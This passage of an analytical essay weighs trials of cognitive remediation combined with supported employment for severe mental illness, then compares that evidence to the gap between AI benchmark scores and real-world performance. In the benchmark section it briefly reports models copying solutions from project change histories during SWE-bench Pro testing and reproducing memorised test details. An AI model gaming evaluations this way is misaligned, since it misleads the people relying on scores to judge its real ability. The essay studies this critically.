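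Other evidence on causation is mixed. *Multi-outcome meta-analysis (MOMA) of cognitive remediation in schizophrenia* (Kambeitz-Ilankovic, Betz and colleagues, 2019) pooled 67 studies of computerised training, with and without a human guide. Its statistical model of how the outcomes relate to one another suggested that cognitive gains lead to better functioning, which in turn eases symptoms. But Taylor and colleagues, who strongly advocate the treatment, concede that in studies of this question improved cognition has usually explained only a small part of the functional benefit. Exercises might also help by giving people confidence or a habit of planning. If so, the cognitive test score would be a poor guide to who will benefit.

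### Work, relationships and lasting effects

The effect on functioning depends on which outcome is measured. van Duin, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *The effect of rehabilitation combined with cognitive remediation on functioning*, pooled 23 trials with 1,819 people with severe mental illness. Adding cognitive training to rehabilitation improved the employment rate (effect size 0.41) and social skills (0.24), but had no significant effect on relationships or community functioning.

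By the standard conversion, an effect size of 0.41 means the odds of employment are about 2.1 times as high. If 30% of people found work with rehabilitation alone, about 47% would do so with the exercises as well. That would be a large benefit for a few dozen hours of training, though individual trials can have disappointing results, as the one by Bell and colleagues did.

Work may have improved most because much of the rehabilitation was aimed at it. That fits the idea of embedding, since people got better at what they practised with help. But van Duin's team found that the type of rehabilitation made no significant difference. The benefit for work did depend on whether the training and rehabilitation had integrated goals, and on patients' education, the intensity of the treatment and the kind of training.

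The analysis by van Duin's team shows that cognitive training improves the results of rehabilitation. The comparison with AI depends more on whether rehabilitation improves the results of cognitive training, for which the team reports only "first indications".

The benefits seem to last. A later meta-analysis of 67 studies with follow-up tests, covering 5,334 participants, found an effect of 0.23 on cognition and 0.26 on functioning at the end of follow-up. Programmes combined with rehabilitation again had better functional results. So did programmes with any kind of transfer technique, although these techniques had made no difference immediately after treatment in Vita's 2021 analysis. Perhaps people need months of ordinary life before such techniques improve functioning. But the follow-up analysis also linked better functioning to group sessions, longer follow-up and a higher share of women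 in the sample, and with so many factors tested, some of these links are likely to be due to chance.

*Key Components of Cognitive Remediation for Schizophrenia* (Van Der Meer, Brands and colleagues, 2025) links 86 studies in a network to compare treatments, including those that no trial has compared directly. The best combination for functioning right after treatment was exercises, a therapist and activities for using the skills elsewhere, with an effect of 0.31. At follow-up, functioning had improved only where programmes also taught strategies. However, no whole type of programme, from computer exercises to integrated treatments, was better than any other, which is evidence against a large advantage for integration.

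Guidelines differ in how strongly they support cognitive remediation. According to Taylor and colleagues, the European Psychiatric Association and the guidelines for Australia and New Zealand recommend it. The guideline body for England and Wales says only that services may consider it as part of recovery programmes, and finds the long-term evidence limited. The American Psychiatric Association suggests it without recommending it, and rates the supporting research as low in strength.

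### What the exercises do without rehabilitation

Vita's estimate for remediation without rehabilitation is small, but its interval of 0.08 to 0.23 excludes zero, so it is too strong to say that remediation helps only when combined with rehabilitation. In Zhu's trial, for example, an interviewer's ratings improved after computerised training compared with usual care. The estimate might shrink further in blinded trials, but at present the evidence favours a small benefit over none.

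The most relevant analysis of drills is *The efficacy of computerized cognitive drill and practice training* (Prikken, Konings and colleagues, 2019), which pooled 24 studies of computer drills with 1,262 patients and left out trials with added rehabilitation. The drills improved attention by 0.31 and working memory by 0.38, but had no significant effect on functioning. *The relationship between cognition and functioning in schizophrenia* gives the effect on functioning as 0.19, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.39, based on ten studies with 521 people.

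Prikken's estimate of 0.19 is slightly larger than the 0.16 that counts as a real effect in Vita's analysis, though people often cite it as evidence that drills do nothing for daily life. Only Vita's result is statistically significant, mainly because it comes from 69 comparisons and Prikken's comes from ten studies. Drills may have a small effect on functioning, but ten studies were too few to tell.

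Vita's estimates for drills are lower. Programmes that taught no strategies had an effect on functioning of 0.09 (interval −0.01 to 0.18), and programmes without an active, trained therapist had an effect of 0.10. Together, the analyses suggest that plain drills have an effect on functioning of between zero and about 0.2.

### Depression and bipolar disorder

Cognitive problems also persist in many people who have recovered from episodes of depression or mania. Miskowiak, Seeberg and colleagues (2022), in *Randomised controlled cognition trials in remitted patients with mood disorders*, found six trials of cognitive remediation published between 2015 and early 2021, with 311 people in all. Remediation improved the main cognitive outcome in two of the six. In one of these, 70 hours of computerised training raised the overall cognitive score of people with bipolar disorder more than 70 hours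 of other computer activities did.

Little of this evidence concerns daily life. In a trial of twelve group sessions for people with bipolar disorder, Gomes and colleagues found gains on five cognitive measures but no effect on functioning or quality of life. The trial had 39 participants, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. Miskowiak's team advise future researchers to help patients carry cognitive gains over into everyday life, but none of the six trials compared training alone with training plus rehabilitation.

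## Which part of the combined treatment improves work

People in a combined programme get computer exercises, lessons in coping strategies, a therapist's attention and help finding a job, all within the same few months. To find out which part helps, several teams have added or removed one part at a time in supported employment, where the main outcome is whether a person gets an ordinary job.

Cognitive training seems to do more when people also get rehabilitation. This has at least four possible explanations, and only two of them involve drills. First, rehabilitation may give people somewhere to use the memory they improved through practice. Someone who can now hold three instructions in mind benefits only when a supervisor gives them three. Second, drills may prepare people for rehabilitation. People with poor attention and memory miss appointments and forget what they rehearsed, so they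 get little from rehabilitation until their cognition improves. Rafael Penadés and colleagues take this view in *The Integration of Cognitive Remediation Therapy into the Whole Psychosocial Rehabilitation Process*. They would consider cognitive remediation before social skills training or cognitive behavioural therapy, and they mention a suggestion that the best time for intensive rehabilitation may be just after the exercises.

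In the other two explanations, the drills themselves don't improve work. People may do better because someone taught them strategies during the exercises, such as repeating an instruction back to check it. Or job support may get people into work while the cognitive training adds nothing. The control groups normally had rehabilitation too, so if this last explanation is right, the apparent benefit of the training must come from something else, such as extra attention from staff, raters who knew who had done the training, or chance.

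| Explanation | Remove the exercises, keep the strategies | Add only strategies to rehabilitation | Who should gain most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunity | Fewer people work | Little change | People whose cognition improves most |
| Readiness | Fewer people work | Little change | People whose poor cognition was holding back their rehabilitation |
| Strategies | No change | More people work | People who use the strategies |
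| Rehabilitation alone | No change | No change | Nobody gains from the cognitive part |

### The four groups a full test needs

The formula given earlier for the claim about embedding compares four groups, and it also works for jobs if *F* is the share of people who get one. The first bracket is then what the drill adds for people who have supported employment, and the second is what it adds for people who don't. Statisticians call the difference between the two brackets an interaction. The opportunity and readiness explanations both predict that it will be positive. If rehabilitation alone produces the improvement, both brackets are zero. They are also zero if strategies alone produce it, provided that all the groups get the same strategy lessons. If only the drill group gets the lessons, the drill will look useful even when only the strategies help.

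A positive interaction can also come from the choice of scale. Suppose exercises multiply the odds of working by 2.6, with or without job support. If 36% of people with job support would find work without the exercises, about 59% would find it with them, a gain of 23 percentage points. If only 10% of people without job support would find work, the exercises would raise that to about 22%, a gain of 12 points. The interaction is then 11 points, although the exercises had the same effect on the odds in both groups. A clinic that wants to know where exercises produce the most jobs should count percentage points, but the 11-point difference would not show that job support changes how the exercises work.

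None of the employment trials below has a group that did drills without job support, so they estimate only the first bracket. The best evidence on the second is Prikken's pooled effect of 0.19 for drills without rehabilitation, but that is for general functioning, not employment. The first bracket is still informative, because if drills add nothing to supported employment, the interaction can be positive only if drills alone do harm.

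### Adding the whole programme

The job support in these trials mostly follows Individual Placement and Support (IPS), the best-studied form of supported employment. In IPS, an employment specialist starts looking for an ordinary job with the person straight away, instead of training them first as older programmes do, and continues to help after they are hired. Exercises added to IPS have to improve on a treatment that already works. *Individual Placement and Support supplemented with cognitive remediation* (Christensen, Nielsen and colleagues, 2015) cites a review of 15 trials in which 59% of people in IPS found competitive work (jobs that are open to anyone and pay at least the minimum wage), compared with 23% of people in the control groups.

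Susan McGurk and Kim Mueser wrote the manual for Thinking Skills for Work, which adds cognitive remediation to supported employment. A cognitive specialist joins the employment team and works out with each client how poor memory or attention may have led them to lose jobs. The client then works through 24 lessons of exercises in the Cogpack software, while the specialist suggests better ways to approach them. The specialist also teaches coping strategies for work, and later advises the client and the employment specialist together.

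This programme has all four of the core elements that experts consider essential and that Vita's team set out to test. Wykes and colleagues add that the exercises should get harder gradually, to challenge people without overwhelming them. They also say the therapist should praise persistence and new approaches more than scores.

McGurk's team reported a trial of the whole programme in 2015, in *Cognitive Enhancement Treatment for People With Mental Illness Who Do Not Respond*. The 107 participants had spent an average of 22 months in supported employment, and had recently either gone at least three months without work or lost a job within three months. The researchers randomly assigned 57 to the programme and 50 to supported employment only. Over two years, 60% of the programme group did some competitive work, compared with 36% of the others. The programme group worked an average of 24 weeks,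 compared with 9 for the others, and earned about twice as much. They also did better on cognitive tests, with an effect size of 0.50.

One participant's case shows how hard it is to tell which part of the treatment helped. Mr. E, aged 28, had enrolled in supported employment six times in five years. He did the exercises, and later tests confirmed his attention had improved. But his specialists also taught him to talk himself through the steps of a stockroom job, to ask for help when something went wrong, and to set a timer on his watch for each task in a maintenance job. He still had the maintenance job three years after the study.

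Something in the combined treatment evidently helped people for whom supported employment had not been enough. The readiness explanation fits this result well, but so does the strategies explanation. Employment specialists in both groups had learned to teach some coping strategies, but people in the programme were taught many more. The 40 people who did at least six computer sessions also spent an average of 26 hours with a cognitive specialist, whom the comparison group did not see, and that attention may itself have helped.

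The combined treatment also helped in other small trials. *Interventions to improve social circumstances of people with mental health conditions* lists a Spanish trial with 57 people in which adding cognitive remediation to IPS multiplied the odds of employment by about 2.6, about the same as in McGurk's 2015 trial. In another trial the odds were 13.7 times as high, but the interval, from 3 to 62, is too wide to say much about the size of the effect. *Vocational Service Models and Approaches to Improve Job Tenure* describes a trial with 145 veterans in temporary sheltered jobs, where those who also had cognitive training worked more hours over the next six months.

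### Taking the exercises out

*A dismantling study of comprehensive cognitive remediation for improving employment outcomes* (McGurk, Mueser and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the programme needs its computer exercises. It randomly assigned 203 unemployed people in IPS to the full programme or to a version without the exercises. Both versions included the cognitive specialist, the coping lessons and the later consultations. All participants had scored at least one standard deviation below the norm on a test of verbal learning or mental flexibility.

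The researchers expected the exercises to help. Over two years, 67% of people in the full programme got competitive work, and so did 70% of people who had no exercises. Weeks worked and wages did not differ reliably either. Both groups improved on the main cognitive score and on 9 of 13 individual tests, by similar amounts. (The paper is not consistent about the employment rates. Counts in a side analysis of substance use add up to 56 of 99 people and 66 of 104, or 57% and 63%. The exercises show no advantage on either set of figures.)

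This counts against both opportunity and readiness, which depend on the exercises having an effect, and it comes from the people who built the programme around those exercises. Bell's 2018 trial supports the same conclusion. Everyone in it had job support, and cognitive training led to no more jobs than simple brain games did.

How much this result counts against the exercises depends on what the trial could have detected. McGurk and colleagues chose a sample that gave them an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.33 on work and 0.28 on cognition, using one-tailed tests, which look for a difference only in the expected direction. They reasoned that a smaller benefit would not justify the expense of the exercises, which is a sensible rule for a clinic. But pooled estimates put the effect of plain drills on functioning at about 0.2 or less, and on the same assumptions this trial had only about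 a 40% chance of detecting an effect of 0.19. The 95% interval calculated from the headline rates runs from 16 percentage points fewer people in work with the exercises to 10 points more.

Attendance makes the result harder to interpret. People in the full programme averaged 12.6 computer sessions and 7.4 strategy sessions, while the other group averaged 11.8 strategy sessions, so the computer exercises seem to have displaced some of the strategy sessions. Equal results could therefore mean that a dozen computer sessions helped about as much as four extra strategy sessions, not that they didn't help. McGurk and colleagues also found no difference when they compared only people who had attended at least six sessions of the main component of their programme. But strategy sessions were unequal there too, at 10.6 and 15.8, and selecting people by attendance undoes the random assignment.

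The trial also had no group with supported employment alone, so McGurk and colleagues compare its results with the 36% from the 2015 trial. They conclude that both versions of the programme improved on supported employment. The comparison is weak, even though the two studies used the same centres and methods. Everyone in the 2015 trial had already done badly in supported employment, but only about half of those in the later trial had, and the 2015 study ran during the 2008 financial crisis. Also, both groups in the later trial achieved about 70%, which the 2015 paper gives as the benchmark for good supported employment with nothing added. The researchers' conclusion has some support, because the later participants had worse symptoms and cognition, and those who had done badly in supported employment before were about as likely to work as the rest.

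So the strategies may have helped, or job support may have produced the whole effect. The improvement in test scores doesn't settle this, because every group received cognitive remediation. McGurk and colleagues argue that people gain little on these tests just from retaking them, which makes a real improvement more likely.

People who did the exercises became more satisfied with their employment programme and their finances than people who didn't, although they earned no more. McGurk and colleagues suggest that people find it rewarding to watch their scores rise over a few weeks. If so, a drill's popularity is a poor guide to whether it gets people jobs.

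### Strategies without exercises

If the strategies produce the benefit, adding them to supported employment without drills should help. Twamley, Thomas and colleagues (2019) tested this with 153 people in *Compensatory cognitive training for people with severe mental illnesses in supported employment*. They offered half of them twelve weekly lessons on remembering future tasks, paying attention, learning and solving problems, and the other half an extra weekly session of job support. Over two years, 40% of the people assigned to the lessons found competitive work, compared with 54% of the others. The difference could be due to chance, but the 95% interval runs from about 29 points worse to 2 points better, so a useful benefit is unlikely.

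After three months, the lessons had improved working memory, depression and satisfaction with life, though none of these gains clearly lasted.

A different employment specialist served each group, and one may have been better at finding people jobs. The lessons also took time from other things, as the exercises did in McGurk's trial. In the first twelve weeks, people taught strategies averaged four sessions of job support, while the others averaged nearly eight. More than half of the participants dropped out before the two years were up, and the researchers assumed that those people did not work. Participants also didn't need cognitive problems to join, so some had little to compensate for. Even so, this is the most direct test of strategies alone, and an hour spent on finding a job seems to have helped at least as much as an hour spent on strategies.

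### The Danish trial

By far the largest of these trials took place in Denmark. In *Effects of Individual Placement and Support Supplemented With Cognitive Remediation*, Christensen, Wallstrøm and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 720 people with severe mental illness to IPS, IPS with extra training, or usual services, which included help from public job centres. The extra training had 24 group sessions of computer exercises, 12 sessions on coping strategies and 6 on social skills at work. It took 30 weeks, during which participants also looked for jobs or courses.

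Over 18 months, people with the extra training worked or studied for an average of 488 hours, people with IPS alone for 411, and people with usual services for 341. The researchers concluded that both forms of IPS improved on usual services and that adding the extra training to IPS had no detectable benefit. Hours varied widely from person to person, so the 95% interval for the 77-hour difference between the two forms of IPS runs from roughly 50 fewer hours with the extra training to 200 more.

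Cognition and social functioning did not differ between the three groups either. The lack of a measurable cognitive gain from the exercises and lessons is a good reason not to add this training to IPS, but it also means the trial could not show how a real gain would affect work for people in IPS.

Mueser and McGurk (2019) argued in a letter, *Limited Conclusions Can Be Reached From Danish Randomized Clinical Trial*, that the study could not support firm conclusions about adding cognitive remediation to IPS. They thought the Danish team had problems delivering IPS, because few participants got competitive jobs, many did non-competitive work, and first jobs were slow to come. They also complained that the team had altered Thinking Skills for Work by replacing Cogpack with CIRCuiTS, cutting the number of individual sessions and, they believed, giving up half of the strategy sessions to make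 room for social skills.

Christensen, Nordentoft and Eplov (2019) replied under the same title. They pointed out that 38% had found competitive jobs and another 31% had enrolled in education, which was also a goal of the trial. Danish companies often want people on benefits to do an unpaid internship first. The average wait for a first job looked long because people who never found one were counted as waiting for all 548 days. Among those who found one, the average was 210 days with IPS and 232 with the extra training. The social skills sessions were added to the strategy sessions without replacing anything. The Danish team agreed that participants had fewer individual sessions and that the trial could not establish whether cognitive remediation improves IPS. They concluded only that services should not adopt it in the form tested.

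Replacing Cogpack is unlikely to explain the Danish result, since removing it altogether made no difference in 2025. The lack of individual sessions is a more plausible cause, but there is evidence against that too. Wykes and colleagues describe a four-group study in which cognitive remediation had little effect on people who practised mostly on their own, while people who worked with a therapist benefited about equally whether individually or in a group.

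Christensen, Wallstrøm and colleagues (2023), in *30-Month Follow-Up of Individual Placement and Support (IPS) and Cognitive Remediation*, used national registers to track later work and study. By 30 months, 65% of people in each IPS group had worked or studied, compared with 53% of people with usual services. People with IPS alone had averaged 25 weeks of competitive work, compared with 21 for people who also had the extra training and 17 for people with usual services. Compared with the IPS-only group, the group with extra training had done slightly better on hours of work or study at 18 months but slightly worse on weeks of work by 30 months, as one would expect if the extra training made no difference.

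### Evidence in favour of the exercises

Van Der Meer and colleagues came to almost the opposite conclusion about exercises. In their network of 86 studies, which covered 6,076 people, only combinations that included both exercises and a therapist improved functioning more than usual care did. Their conference abstract does not give how many trials tested each combination.

The number of trials matters because a combination tested in only a few will seldom beat usual care by a statistically reliable margin, however good it is. According to Wykes and colleagues, every cognitive remediation programme includes exercises. If that is nearly true, very few trials can have tested strategies without them. Even if one combination reliably beats usual care and another does not, that doesn't show that the two differ from each other.

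McGurk and colleagues cite Vita's meta-analysis as contrary evidence, saying it found that programmes with exercises did no better than programmes without them. But Vita's team counted a programme as having exercises only if it offered at least 20 hours of practice. Their result is better evidence that long practice adds little beyond short practice than that practice is useless.

A German trial compared drills with strategies more directly and gave both groups the same help in using what they learned. *Predictors of gains in social functioning after cognitive remediation in schizophrenia* (Kamp, Riesbeck and colleagues, 2026) analysed 174 people at six hospitals. Some had Integrated Social Cognition and Social Skills Therapy (ISST), which uses strategies to teach people to read emotions and handle social situations. The others had neurocognitive training, mainly repetitive drills in memory,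 attention and planning. Each treatment had ten individual sessions, five group sessions, two sessions in real-life settings and a final feedback session. Functioning improved by similar amounts in both groups.

If strategies caused most of the improvement, the people doing mostly drills should have improved less. But the trial had no untreated group, so everyone may have improved because of the therapist, the real-life sessions or the passing of time.

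Kamp's team also looked at who improved most, which bears on readiness. If poor cognition is the obstacle, people with the worst cognition should gain the most from removing it. The researchers expected this, but the people who improved most had been faster at the start on a test of matching symbols to numbers. This is weak evidence against readiness, because those people might have improved more than the others even without treatment, and the team tried many predictors without correcting for the number of tests.

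### Why the results disagree

| Added to job support | Compared with | Found competitive work |
|---|---|---|
| Exercises and strategies, for people who had done badly in supported employment (2015 trial) | Supported employment with some coping advice | 60% and 36% |
| Exercises and strategies (McGurk and colleagues) | Strategies | 67% and 70% |
| Strategies (Twamley and colleagues) | Extra sessions of job support | 40% and 54% |
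| Exercises, strategies and social skills (Christensen and colleagues) | IPS alone | 65% and 65% (work or education) |

Chance alone probably doesn't explain the conflict between these trials. In 2025 the full programme did 3 points worse than strategies alone, and in Twamley's trial strategies did 14 points worse than extra job support. Together, these results imply that the full programme should do about 17 points worse than job support, yet in 2015 it did 24 points better. The discrepancy of about 40 points is nearly three times its standard error, so the trials probably differ in something that affects the result.

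The most promising explanation is the difference in who took part. Good supported employment gets well over half of people into work, and memory may never have been the obstacle for many of them. Everyone in the 2015 trial had already had that help without lasting success, so cognitive problems are more likely to have held them back. In their reply, the Danish team likewise suggested that the training might help motivated people who still have no work after 18 months of IPS. About half of the participants in the 2025 trial had also done badly in supported employment before, so comparing the people in that half who did the exercises with those who didn't would be a useful but small check.

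The network analysis and the 2025 trial may also disagree because their comparison groups received different care. Compared with usual care, exercises with a therapist add regular contact, encouragement and some structure to the week. People who already have a cognitive specialist and strategy lessons get most of that without the exercises. Both results could then be right, and exercises would be one of several ways to provide the same help. The outcomes also differ. "Functioning" in the network analysis includes much besides jobs, and having a job also depends on an employer.

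Finally, the large benefits come from small trials, two of them by the programme's developers, while the largest trial found none. Metcalfe, Mueser and Drake (2026), in *Large trials of psychosocial interventions*, note that large trials of mental health treatments typically report smaller effects. In the three IPS trials they examined, each with more than 1,000 people, IPS raised employment by 19, 3 and 10 percentage points. The 19-point gain came from the trial with the most careful recruitment, which enrolled the kind of people IPS was designed for. In the other two, many participants never took up the treatment. Weak participation could also have reduced the effect of the Danish training. But Metcalfe and colleagues accept that large trials can show smaller effects because they are more accurate, and publication bias can inflate the results of small ones.

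Exercises probably add little to supported employment once someone is teaching strategies, and the case for strategies on their own is no stronger. The best remaining case for embedded drills is for people who have already tried good rehabilitation without success. Testing this properly would require all four groups in the formula, and about four times as many people as a two-group trial looking for an effect of the same size. Under the 2025 trial's assumptions, detecting an interaction of 0.22, the gap in Vita's pooled results, would take about 1,800 patients. Filling the same four groups with AI models would cost far less.

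## How benchmark scores differ from performance in use

Researchers in the clinical trials examined whether people who improved on cognitive tests also improved at work. The usual complaint about AI benchmarks is instead that a model scoring 80% does not get 80% of real tasks right. This can be true even when every gain on the benchmark carries over to real work.

Suppose a model scores 40% on a benchmark and succeeds at 20% of the real tasks the benchmark stands for. A year later, its successor scores 80% and succeeds at 40%. The level gap, the difference between the score and the success rate in use at one time, has doubled from 20 points to 40. The slope, the change in performance in use per point gained on the benchmark, is 20 ÷ 40, or 0.5. Someone who looks only at the gap will think the benchmark has become more misleading, even though the new model succeeds at real tasks twice as often.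 If the successor had succeeded at 60% of real tasks, the gap would have stayed at 20 points and the slope would have been 1. If it had still succeeded at only 20%, the slope would have been zero, as with the patient who recalls more words but is no closer to getting a job.

The comparison with drills depends on the slope, which is how much performance in use improves as benchmark scores rise. Most of the published evidence is about the level gap, the difference between a model's benchmark score and its performance in use. This gap is easier to measure because it requires testing only one model at one time, whereas measuring the slope requires several models that differ in ability.

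Gains on a benchmark can carry over to new data even when scores on the new data are lower. ImageNet is a benchmark of photographs that a program has to sort into 1,000 categories. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues followed the original procedure to build a new set of test photographs, then ran existing programs on it. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the programs that did better on the old photographs also did better on the new ones, by a slightly larger margin.

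The new photographs served the same purpose as the old ones, so this is near transfer. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) studied farther transfer. They tested models with ImageNet accuracy between 57% and 83% on six sets of images collected for practical jobs, such as identifying animals photographed by automatic cameras. On several of the six, higher ImageNet accuracy did not consistently bring better results. A gain can therefore carry over fully to a new version of the same test but hardly at all to some practical jobs.

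A language model's level of performance in use can differ from its benchmark score because the score is inflated, the benchmark's tasks leave out part of the job, or people use the model for different tasks and in different ways than the benchmark's designers did.

### Inflated scores

In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) checked for leaked answers by writing a new set of school arithmetic problems, GSM1k, to match a popular public benchmark. Some models did clearly worse on the new problems, and the drop tended to be larger for models that could more readily reproduce the public ones. The scores of the leading models at the time hardly dropped.

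OpenAI found clearer signs of leakage when it retired SWE-bench Verified. It used one model to prompt three others, each from a different company, for up to 15 turns per task. All three could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the problem for at least some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash could do so given only a task's identification number.

This shows that the answers were in the training data, but not how much they raised scores. OpenAI concludes that gains on the benchmark no longer reflect meaningful gains in real software work. That conclusion goes further than the evidence, which consists of leaked answers and faulty tests and includes no measurement of real work.

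The faulty tests mostly lower scores. OpenAI had engineers review 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In one, the tests require a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the problem description, so a correct solution that uses a different name would fail.

Those faulty tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark, or 82 tasks. If no model could pass them honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84%, and the best model at the time had 80.9%. This close to the limit, a model that became much better at real work could barely raise its score, while one that had memorised a few function names could still move up. GPT-5.2 passed 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its written reasoning mentioned a parameter that the tests required and the software version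 that had introduced it.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Most of the faults made tasks unfairly hard. In 4% to 9% of tasks, depending on who reviewed them, the main fault was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass.

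Roughly 24% of the tasks are broken in a way that makes them unfairly hard, so even a model that passed every one of those lenient tasks could honestly score only about 76%. The best score is higher than that. Either the reviewers were too harsh about some tasks, or models are guessing unstated requirements well, or they have seen the answers. There is some evidence for the last explanation. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' own change histories during the test. Epoch AI deletes the later part of that history before running SWE-bench Verified.

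### Tasks that leave out part of the job

A benchmark score can be accurate and still cover only part of the work. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and 28.5% used only tasks made up for the benchmark. One of the paper's examples is a school mathematics competition that bans calculators and so uses numbers that are easy to work with. A model could do well on it and still fail with larger numbers.

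Less than a third of the benchmarks came with a comparison to a more realistic setting, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. The second figure matters for slope. If nobody knows whether a three-point difference between two models is real, nobody can say what it is worth in use. (The reviewers' own judgements were not very consistent. When two of them coded the same article, their agreement was about halfway between chance and perfect.)

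SWE-bench Verified is closer to real work than most benchmarks because its tasks are real bugs in real projects. Its main omission is the review that follows a fix, and METR measured how much difference this makes. METR had four maintainers judge 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. The maintainers also judged 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and would have accepted only 68% of them. Since maintainers evidently disagree with one another or with their own earlier decisions, METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68 to adjust for this.

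After this correction, the acceptance rate averaged 24 percentage points below the pass rate on the automated tests, with a standard error of 2.7. Without it, the gap was 35 points. Some rejected changes were merely badly written, but others broke something else or did not fix the bug.

METR counted every change that failed the tests as one that maintainers would have rejected. It checked this on a small sample covering 27 tasks and found one where the tests had rejected valid work. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's audit, which found serious faults in more than half of the commonly failed tasks. METR's sample came from only three projects, and a failed attempt at a faulty task may still be wrong. But if the tests reject valid work as often as OpenAI's figures suggest, the true level gap is smaller than 24 points.

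Another approach is to add the missing part of the job to the benchmark. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks that open-source maintainers built from their own projects, spending more than 40 hours on each. The maintainers listed the requirements they would insist on before accepting a change. A solution that fails any of these "blockers" scores zero, while other solutions get a weighted share of the marks.

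One task is to send all of a program's warnings through a single new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning, but printed the remaining lines directly to the place where warnings currently go. The program's output was correct, so the code would pass a test of behaviour. But if someone later changed the function to send warnings elsewhere, the remaining lines would still go to the old place. The maintainers had decided that this fault was enough to block the change. On the 100 hardest tasks, Opus 4.8 scored 34.3%, the best of any model at the time.

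Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) has larger tasks and 43% more blockers, many of them about things a good engineer would infer. For example, if the description mentions a bug in one part of the code and a neighbouring part has the same bug, the model should fix both. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score at launch, 45.5%, and in November Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2.

The 45.5% score includes partial credit for quality, so it is not the share of changes a maintainer would accept. Tests and a language model, rather than the maintainers themselves, judge the submissions against criteria the maintainers wrote. Cognition also sells a coding agent and has an interest in showing that other benchmarks miss something. Still, FrontierCode's scoring is closer to what a project needs, and scores are well below those on the older tests, as one would expect if the older tests left out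 part of the job.

### Users and settings

A model can do a whole task well and still be of little help if people leave out important facts or misread the reply. Andrew Bean, who led the review of 445 benchmarks, also led a randomised study of this, *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025). His team gave 1,298 people in the UK short medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some had help from one of three language models, and the rest used whatever they normally would at home.

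When the researchers gave the scenarios straight to the models, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, no better than the control group. This is unusually clean evidence that users can cause a level gap, because the models and scenarios were the same in both cases. The study did not test slope, meaning whether people get more help from better models. Its three models dated from 2024, and it did not follow successive generations.

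*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a laboratory study by the research group Active Site, had a similar outcome. It randomly assigned 153 novices to work through a series of biology tasks with either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. The share who completed the whole series did not differ significantly between the groups, but so few people in either group completed it that the comparison could easily have missed a modest benefit.

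Experts can also fail to benefit from AI. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) had 16 developers list 246 real tasks from projects they had worked on for an average of five years, then randomly decided for each task whether AI was allowed. The developers took 19% longer when it was. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%, so developers' impressions are poor evidence of how much a model helps.

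The models of the time could solve about half of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified on their own. In the trial, they instead assisted developers who already knew the code better than any model could learn it from a prompt. The projects averaged over a million lines of code and had unwritten conventions. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output.

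Becker and colleagues contrast this with an earlier experiment in which programmers had to write a very simple web server that passed a set of visible tests. AI made them 56% faster. That task is much like a benchmark task. The kind of task probably explains some of the gap between 56% faster and 19% slower, but not necessarily all of it, because the people and tools also differed between the two studies.

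A benchmark score also depends on the software around the model. In February 2026 Epoch AI improved the tools, limits and test environment it uses for SWE-bench Verified, and the same models scored significantly higher. A company that uses a model with better or worse tools than those in the benchmark should therefore expect a different result.

Finally, users differ in what they need done. Gans (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, sets out why a single average misleads when a model is good at some tasks and bad at others. A simple version of the idea needs three quantities for each type of task *i*: its share of the benchmark, *b*; its share of the user's work, *w*; and the model's error rate on it, *e*. Then

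$$\text{errors in use} - \text{errors on the benchmark} = \sum_i (w_i - b_i)\,e_i.$$

The sum is positive when the tasks the model handles worst make up a larger share of the user's work than of the benchmark. Gans argues that this part of the gap is predictable, since a firm can calculate it if it knows its mix of work and how well the model does on each type of task.

Suppose a benchmark consists of 80% work on well-known public software and 20% work on a company's private code, and a model succeeds at 90% of the first and 50% of the second. It scores 82%. At a firm with the opposite mix of work, it succeeds 58% of the time. If a new version reaches 98% on public software and stays at 50% on private code, the benchmark score rises by 6.4 points and the firm's success rate by 1.6, a slope of 0.25 points at the firm per point on the benchmark. If the new version instead improves from 50%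 to 60% on private code and not at all on public software, the benchmark score rises by 2 points and the firm's success rate by 8, a slope of 4. The slope therefore depends on which tasks the new model is better at and on the user's mix of work.

Gans recommends that providers publish results by type of task so that buyers can reweight them. Microsoft's *What AI benchmarks are not telling you* (2026), an article by one of the company's developer advocates, suggests that teams try models on five to ten of their own tasks. That would expose a model that cannot handle a firm's private code at all, but it would not distinguish models that perform similarly. With ten tasks and a true success rate of 80%, the standard error is about 13 percentage points, so a team could not tell a model with an 88% success rate from one with 92%.

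### Do better scores bring better work?

The same Microsoft article states that benchmark scores improve faster than real-world outcomes because developers train models on tasks that resemble the benchmarks. This is plausible, but the article gives no data for it.

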